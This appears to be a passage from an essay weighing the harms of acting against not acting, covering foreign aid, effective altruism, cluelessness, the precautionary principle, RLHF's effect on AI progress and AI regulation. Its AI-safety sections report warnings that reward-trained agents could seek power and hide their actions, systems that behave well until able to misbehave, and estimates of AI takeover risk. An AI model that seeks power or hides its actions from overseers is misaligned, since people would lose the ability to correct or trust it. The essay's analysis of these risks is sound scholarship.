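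Defenders of the status quo can reply that a long track record is itself evidence, and Bostrom and Ord accept this for some things. Evolution, for example, has probably set the ratio of heart size to body size about right, because a worse ratio would have died out. But they point out that this reasoning works only if the environment and the trade-offs have stayed the same, and if whatever did the selecting favoured what we now care about. They also accept that the difficulty of changing can outweigh the benefit, as it might if the United States went metric. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that defenders of the status quo have another way to answer the test, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suppose. The test is a way to decide who owes an explanation, and it doesn't settle whether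 that explanation will be good.

### Three ways aid might do harm

Foreign aid is a hard case for both critics and defenders of intervention. Donors are far away and recipients can't vote them out, but people often die without help.

William Easterly, a former World Bank economist, blames aid's failures on a lack of feedback. In *The White Man's Burden* (2006), he contrasts "planners", who set grand targets from a distance, with "searchers", who find out what people want and get rewarded for supplying it. A shop that sells bad goods loses its customers, but an aid agency that delivers nothing can keep its funding, because the rich taxpayers who pay for it never see the results. Easterly complains that the West spent $2.3 trillion over five decades and still didn't get twelve-cent malaria medicines to the children who needed them, which is a complaint about too little treatment as much as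 too much. He still wants aid to pay for vaccines, antibiotics and other basic goods, with independent checks on whether they arrive.

Dambisa Moyo, a Zambian-born economist who worked at Goldman Sachs, argues in *Dead Aid* (2009) that a steady flow of cheap money to African governments feeds corruption and lets them put off building an economy that could do without it. She proposes telling governments that the money will stop in five years, so that they turn to trade and borrowing. She exempts emergency relief and charities from her main attack, although in her best-known story a charitable donation of 100,000 mosquito nets bankrupts a local net maker with ten employees.

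Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2015, argues in *The Great Escape* (2013) that large-scale aid weakens the institutions poor countries most need. He reasons that a government that needs taxes has to give people something in return, while one that gets its money from abroad can neglect them. He accepts that health aid has saved many lives, but he would rather rich countries helped poor people by spending money outside poor countries, for instance on research into tropical diseases.

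Economists have struggled to test these political claims because donors often send more money to countries that are already in trouble. Nunn and Qian (2014) found that American food aid prolonged civil wars. Christian and Barrett later showed that the same method can produce a similar result from unrelated trends. Deaton's mechanism is plausible, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the size of its effect.

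Researchers have much better estimates for particular health programmes. A 2018 Cochrane review by Pryce and colleagues pooled five trials of insecticide-treated nets, with about 200,000 participants. The nets cut child deaths from all causes by 17%, or about 5.6 deaths a year for every 1,000 children protected. Because this figure covers all causes, it would include any hidden harm that killed children during the trials. If 30,000 of Moyo's 100,000 nets each protected one young child, they would prevent about 168 deaths a year at the trial rate. Child mortality has fallen since those trials and mosquitoes have become more resistant to insecticide, but even a third of that effect would save 56 children a year, compared with the loss of ten jobs.

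The philosopher Alice Crary (2024) objects that trials don't guarantee that aid will work in real life. She is right, and vitamin A is a good example. Reviews of the trials suggested that supplements cut child deaths by 12% to 24%, but GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, now estimates a reduction of only 1% to 11%. It still funds the supplements in places where it expects them to do the most good, and rates a recent grant at 25 times its benchmark for cost-effectiveness. A treatment with a smaller benefit can still be well worth funding when it is cheap and does little harm.

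These trials can't answer Deaton's question, because they compare villages or households within the same country, and a weaker national government would affect both groups. His objection is therefore strongest against large payments to governments and weakest against goods that go straight to patients.

### The American aid cuts of 2025

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in American foreign aid, and within days officials had told most programmes to stop work. A waiver for life-saving aid followed, but many clinics had trouble getting paid. By March the administration had cancelled 83% of the programmes run by USAID, the main American aid agency. Taleb's *via negativa* favours removing things over adding them, and these cuts removed aid on a very large scale.

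Most published figures for the resulting deaths come from models. Cavalcanti, Rasella and colleagues (2025), in the *Lancet*, compared USAID funding with death rates in 133 countries from 2001 to 2021, then projected 14 million extra deaths by 2030 if most of the money were withdrawn, with a range from 8.5 million to 19.7 million. Countries that received more aid may have differed in ways the model missed, and other donors or local governments may fill part of the gap, so the estimate could easily be too high. Kenny and Sandefur at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, worked from the fall in actual spending and estimated 500,000 to 1 million deaths for 2025. In 2026 Rasella's group widened its projection to cuts by all major donors and estimated 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if the cuts were mild and 22.6 million if they were severe.

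Observed deaths are much harder to find. The United Nations child-mortality estimates published in March 2026 run only to 2024, the year before the cuts. Many poor countries don't register most deaths, so researchers depend on household surveys that ask mothers about the children they have lost. The United States had paid for the largest set of these, the Demographic and Health Surveys, and it cancelled that funding too. Researchers saw the effects on services sooner. Reuters reported, using South African laboratory data, that tests of whether HIV treatment was working fell by up to 21% in some groups within months. It would be wrong to add such figures to the modelled totals, because they count missed tests rather than deaths.

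In the SMART trial (2006), researchers randomly assigned 5,472 HIV patients either to continuous drug treatment or to planned breaks whenever their immune-cell counts were high enough. The patients who took breaks were 2.6 times as likely to die or develop a serious infection or cancer linked to AIDS. People whose clinics have closed don't have doctors to monitor them and restart the drugs, as those patients did.

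Like stopping statins, ending a programme that people depend on is an intervention with its own harms and burden of proof. It doesn't return people to the position they would have been in without the programme. If a donor had never paid for a country's HIV clinics, the government might have built some. After twenty years of foreign funding, it can't replace them in a week. If Deaton is right that aid stops governments from building their own services, that makes it more dangerous to withdraw the aid suddenly.

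The critics' proposals looked very different from the cuts. Moyo would have given governments five years' notice. Easterly wanted money to move towards whatever reached patients, which requires someone to keep measuring what does.

### Wenar's charge against effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how a given amount of money or time can do the most good for others. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, attacked it in *Wired* in March 2024. One of his main charges was that it advertises the good its charities do and neglects the harm. GiveWell's front page gave the number of lives it had saved, and Wenar thought an honest page would also give the number of deaths it had caused. He mentioned people fishing with donated bed nets, which may deplete fish stocks, and the danger that robbers will kill someone for a charity's cash.

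Wenar compared aid to drugs that doctors prescribe despite known side effects, and he did not say it was useless. In medical terms, he was pointing to iatrogenic harm, but many readers thought he had shown iatrogenics, meaning harm that outweighs the benefit.

In *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people*, the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2024), replied that the fishing was trivial compared with the lives saved. He had at first treated it as far-fetched, but corrected himself when a reader pointed to documented cases. He also calculated that if a trillion dollars of aid since the end of colonial rule had added only one year to African life expectancy and achieved nothing else, it would still have bought at least a billion years of life, at about $1,000 each. Rich countries routinely pay $50,000 or more for an extra year. The one-year figure is an assumption, but it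 shows how little aid would have to achieve to be worth the money.

GiveWell said that its estimates already allowed for side effects. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* describes how GiveWell's staff searched for gaps in their research on four charities that had received over a billion dollars on its advice. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* lists what changed, and shows that looking harder for mistakes doesn't always lead to doing less. Checking disease figures against several sources led GiveWell to turn down about $14 million in grants it would probably have made, but also to make about $34 million in grants it would probably have turned down.

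In a comment on Wenar's later *Open Letter to Young EAs*, one reader accused him of "extreme omission bias" for asking readers to picture the victims of action but not the victims of inaction, and added that some children would probably die of malaria because his article had put donors off. Another commenter replied that Wenar had never discouraged giving itself, only asked for more attention to side effects. Both can be right, since an article can put donors off without recommending that anyone stop giving.

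In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Schliesser (2024) agrees with the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that neither side effects nor uncertainty is enough to defeat the case for giving. But he thinks Pettigrew overlooked Wenar's point about power. Money from far away reliably benefits the people who work for aid organisations, and it can shift local incentives against the poorest. Schliesser also notes that South Korea grew rich within a generation for reasons that had little to do with charity. That is a good argument for also working on trade and institutions, though it doesn't help a child who needs a bed net this year.

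Wenar is right that harms belong in the accounts. They should also be listed separately, because a net figure doesn't show that the person killed by a robber and the person saved by a vaccine are different people. But a donor deciding whether to give still needs the net figure, and none of Wenar's examples suggests that it is negative.

In a 2018 article on accidental harm for 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel warned that newcomers to a small field can damage its reputation, drive out better projects or lock in a bad early choice. They recommended consulting experienced people and avoiding actions that are hard to reverse. They also described the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups can each launch a risky project and nine judge it harmful, the tenth may launch it anyway, so the most optimistic group decides the outcome even when its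 judgement is the least accurate. This warning is more specific and more useful than Taleb's because it identifies when a well-meaning person should defer to others.

### When nobody knows whether the total effect is good

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers side effects that, unlike those in Wenar's examples, nobody can measure. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. That may change which children they conceive, and one of those children's descendants could become a dictator. The unforeseen effects will almost certainly outweigh the help you gave.

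Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and argues that it is harmless. For every story in which helping the lady across the road leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two cancel in the expected value, which leaves the immediate benefit to her as a reason to help.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. A bed net that saves a child also affects the size of the population, both directly and because parents may have fewer children when more survive. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad, and the effect could be larger than the benefit to the child. Greaves also mentions a political example, Emily Clough's worry that outside health services reduce the pressure on governments to provide their own. The arguments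 on each side aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

This is sign uncertainty, and someone who doesn't know whether acting is better doesn't know whether leaving things alone is better either. Suppose that a net does 100 units of foreseeable good, and that its indirect effects could be worth anything from −300 to +300. Distributing it could leave the world anywhere from 200 units worse off to 400 units better off than withholding it, so withholding it could forgo up to 400 units of good. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about enhancement, arguing that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains.

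Other considerations can still favour waiting. The money may do more good elsewhere, a short delay may bring better information, or one possible outcome may be ruin. Each is a specific reason that someone can check, and none follows from not knowing whether an intervention will do more good than harm.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops a proposal to set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide on the rest. It concludes that this approach favours helping people now over trying to shape the far future. The approach's main weakness is that it can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. The problem remains open. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered up to $50,000 for an essay that solved it or decisively refuted the case that impartial altruists have no guidance at all. Even if that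 case succeeds, it applies only to people trying to add up every consequence for everyone, for ever. A donor who gives bed nets because children are dying of malaria has a reason to act that doesn't depend on the total.

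## AI safety work and AI regulation that may backfire

Taleb wants a stricter rule than the break-even comparison for actions that might cause ruin, a loss from which the whole system cannot recover. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that the proposers of such an action should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe before anyone goes ahead. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis when harm stays local and people can recover from it.

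Taleb and colleagues treat nuclear power on a modest scale as a local risk, because a meltdown damages one region, but they treat genetically modified crops as a risk of ruin, because the plants can spread and nobody can recall them. Most plant scientists disagree, and in 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that the modified crops then on sale were worse for human health than ordinary ones. Taleb and colleagues would reply that a clean record so far can't rule out ruin later. So a lot depends on who decides that ruin is possible, and their paper doesn't offer a test that both sides would accept.

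### The arithmetic of ruin

Part of the case for a special rule is that small risks accumulate when repeated. If an action has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing ruin, taking it 10,000 times brings the chance of ruin to about 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000). With more repetitions ruin becomes nearly certain, so Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

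That follows only if the risk stays roughly constant. If it halves after each exposure, the total risk never exceeds 2 in 10,000. If it declines more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its first value, ruin does eventually become certain, but the total risk after a million exposures is still only about 0.14%. The risk could also rise for a technology that becomes more powerful each year.

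The paper's other argument is that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite and even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. This fails when both options carry some chance of ruin, because a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite loss then counts as much as a one-in-two chance. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach says he is more afraid that people won't build AI, according to Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach*, because he thinks climate change and supervolcanoes are more likely to wipe us out. If all ruin is infinitely harmful, his argument is as decisive as the argument for stopping. Choosing between them requires comparing probabilities, which the paper's argument was meant to make unnecessary.

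The comparison gives little support to Bach's point about volcanoes. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the length of time humans have survived to calculate that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Dangers that people have created are a better reason to want powerful AI soon, since we have no long record of surviving them.

An absolute priority on avoiding extinction could also require us to enslave most of humanity for several centuries if that made extinction much less likely, according to an objection in a Khaleej Times article. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) offers a more usable rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. That rule works with very large but finite harms, and it still lets us compare the dangers on each side.

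### Removing a threat or adding protection

When a threat of ruin already exists, Taleb and colleagues prefer to reduce or remove its cause, which is *via negativa* again. They also accept barriers that stop a failure from spreading, and other actions if someone has carefully checked their global effects. But they distrust protective measures that add something new, which they think are "almost guaranteed to induce unforeseen consequences". Most things people do have unforeseen consequences, though, and these may be small. Adding something new can also work well, as vaccination did in eradicating smallpox.

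The paper doesn't discuss AI. Taleb's comments in asiae.co.kr's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?* (February 2026) are about fragile share prices and possible bankruptcies among software companies. What follows is therefore an inference from the paper's reasoning, not Taleb's stated opinion.

The reasoning would favour not building the most advanced AI at all, since that removes the source of the threat. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, would be suspect because it adds protection while the threat keeps growing. A safety-minded company that builds advanced AI would be the worst of the three, because it adds another source of the threat.

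This ranking oversimplifies the real choice. Not building AI removes the threat only if everyone stops, and one company's restraint may just change who builds it first. A worldwide halt would probably need chip controls and data centre inspections, which are large new interventions with their own side effects. If somebody is going to build the technology anyway, forgoing alignment research would leave it with less protection.

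*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), a philosophy paper, raises a similar suspicion through the analogy of a rock climber who is doomed to fall. Equipment that keeps the climber on the rock longer only leads to a fall from higher up. Similarly, safety measures that delay an AI failure may give the system time to become more powerful, so that the eventual failure does more damage.

This argument is hard to fault if failure is certain. If it isn't, whether safety work backfires depends on probabilities and amounts of damage that nobody knows. Suppose that without safety work there is a 50% chance of a failure that does 10 units of damage, an expected loss of 5. Safety work then lets developers build systems whose failure would do 100 units of damage. The expected loss rises to 20 if the work cuts the chance of failure to 20%, but falls to 2 if it cuts the chance to 2%.

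### RLHF and what would have happened without it

People who think alignment research has already backfired usually point to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. When asked a question, it may produce more questions, because text often continues that way. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce answers the second model scores highly.

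Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step towards the harder problem of training AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. But RLHF also made language models much better products. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* said that even people who cared only about capabilities should take an interest. ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with RLHF, came out that November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

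*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defended the work that month. Christiano argued that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, and that several more ambitious methods use the same components. He thought RLHF had so far mattered little commercially, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would eventually have adopted it without his work. He also expected that holding it back would slow progress at first, then make it more abrupt once people noticed what the models could already do. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

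Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed the success to a convenient, free chat window and to the public not having noticed how good the models had become.

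Their estimates were closer than their tone suggested. Habryka estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was happy to accept. Christiano thought releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought eight to sixteen. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share must be smaller unless ChatGPT would have failed without it.

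Their main disagreement is therefore about what would have happened if alignment researchers had left RLHF alone. There is a little evidence. OpenAI released one model trained to imitate highly rated answers and then a successor trained with RLHF, and Christiano judged the improvement real but modest. Critics pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which they believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. It behaved so erratically that they doubted anyone could sell it. Their belief about its training was a guess, however, and another commenter blamed its behavior on poor training data.

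Another critic argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, alignment researchers had achieved nothing. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters. He is right, but this applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If RLHF arrived a year early, safety researchers had an extra year to study it and companies had an extra year to sell it. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say whether RLHF is a case of iatrogenics in Taleb's sense. A delay of a few weeks seems acceptable in return for useful safety research. Habryka's other worry, that ChatGPT drew more companies into the race, is more serious, because having more competitors makes it harder for any of them to slow down.

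The argument has since widened from RLHF to alignment research as a whole. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning.

Christiano has also become much more worried. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warns that developers now train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. The warning doesn't retract his defence of RLHF, since the reward can come from automatic tests as well as human ratings. But it means the harder problem he hoped RLHF would help with is still unsolved, while the systems have become far more capable.

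### Labs founded out of fear

People who feared AI helped found and fund the leading AI companies. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, wrote about the danger before the company existed. He and Demis Hassabis met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a 2010 conference organised by an institute concerned about superintelligent machines. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people probably couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, gave it $30 million in 2017. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who had funded research on AI risk for years, led its first big investment round.

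Each of these companies could argue that AI was coming anyway and that more careful people should lead its development. But anyone who distrusts the current leader can make the same argument, and each time someone acts on it, another company joins the race. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj adds that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, pushed OpenAI to use a whole new supercomputer of 10,000 chips for a single language model when many colleagues were sceptical. henryaj concedes that all this might have happened anyway. Google researchers with no particular interest in alignment invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google had plenty of money and chips. Safety-minded founders probably sped up AI development, but nobody can say whether by months or by years.

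Anthropic argues in its defence that some safety research needs the most capable models, and that a company at the frontier can set standards that others follow. Some early evidence supported the second claim. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within about eight months. But *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to Ngo, says that Anthropic has since weakened its commitments and that its example never led to comparable rules at Musk's xAI. The reply still finds no better plan than relying on Anthropic.

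Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute is more optimistic. He argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for failures that customers notice, like a chatbot that ignores instructions. It is much less reassuring about a system that behaves well until it has the power to misbehave, since customers would be satisfied until then.

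In its early years, Anthropic was widely understood to be avoiding pushing the frontier of AI forward, but that description is no longer fair. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that an Anthropic model had set a new record on Epoch's capabilities index. Any safety benefit from Anthropic's presence now has to be large enough to offset the risk from the pace it sets.

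Christiano is making a similar bet from inside OpenAI. He joined its nonprofit board in September 2026 while saying that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He then put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the next year at 4%. Two months later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his view that the labs should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said of this work, as quoted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). His proposal is closer to *via negativa* than anything else the companies' defenders suggest. If the labs ignore him, his place on the board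 will be weak evidence that insiders can slow AI development.

### Whether AI rules serve the companies they regulate

Critics of AI regulation often confuse three harms that have different evidence and different remedies. Companies may shape the rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. The rules may entrench large firms, even if nobody intended that, because small firms can't afford to comply. And lawmakers may commit to rules before they understand the technology.

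The computer scientist Timnit Gebru describes AI companies' approach as "a ploy for regulatory capture" that avoids liability under existing laws (quoted in Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI models, and licences are a classic way to keep out competitors.

AI companies mostly tried to block or weaken actual bills, which suggests that they didn't want strict rules as a barrier to rivals. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic got it amended and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A milder bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 with Anthropic's support. OpenAI had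 asked Newsom to let companies comply with state rules by following federal or European arrangements instead.

Weakening a law is also a worrying kind of influence. But if the rules are too lenient, the remedy is stricter rules or less lobbying rather than no rules, which several of the same companies would have preferred to SB 1047.

### What European privacy law did to small firms

The evidence for entrenchment is better, and much of it comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. Within a week of the law taking effect, the websites had cut their use of suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They mostly kept the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook.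 Most of the change disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators scrutinized most.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found a larger effect in Google's app store, where the law drove out about a third of the available apps and the number of new ones fell by half. Neither result measures the value of the privacy that people gained, but both suggest that a broad law can hurt small firms far more than lawmakers intended.

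GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, while SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. SB 53 therefore places little burden on a start-up with ten employees. Exempting small firms can reduce the entrenchment of large ones, but it adds some risk because a small firm may also build something dangerous. Newsom made this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

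### Rules fixed too early

The European Union's AI Act is the best example of lawmakers regulating a technology before they understood it. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, but almost nothing on general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers had to add duties for those models. These duties have applied since August 2025.

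The rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them weren't ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, and Parliament and national governments agreed on those dates in May 2026. By then companies had spent money preparing for the original deadline, and people whom a hiring system treats unfairly will wait longer for protection. Still, the delay shows that an early rule can be changed.

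California avoided this problem by leaving most of the details to the companies. SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law is unlikely to become outdated, because companies can change their frameworks as the technology changes. But it also can't require much of a company that writes a weak framework. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* complains that xAI only has to comply with its own framework, which the post calls primitive.

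The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more broadly to precautionary rules. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, he argues that people applying the precautionary principle consider the harm a new technology might do but neglect the harm of going without it. Rules that slow AI could delay new vaccines, for example. This criticism is fair, and it applies equally to people who count the harms of regulation but forget the harms of having none. Without specific rules, companies decide how much risk everyone else will bear, and courts deal with the damage afterwards. That works tolerably for a faulty product whose victims can sue, but not for ruin, because no court would be left to hear the case.

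Waiting for better information also has risks. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, pointed out that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, before anyone knows its effects. By the time the effects are clear, it is often too entrenched to change. A modest early rule can help with both problems if it produces information. Lawmakers could learn from California's incident reports which failures are happening before they write the next law.
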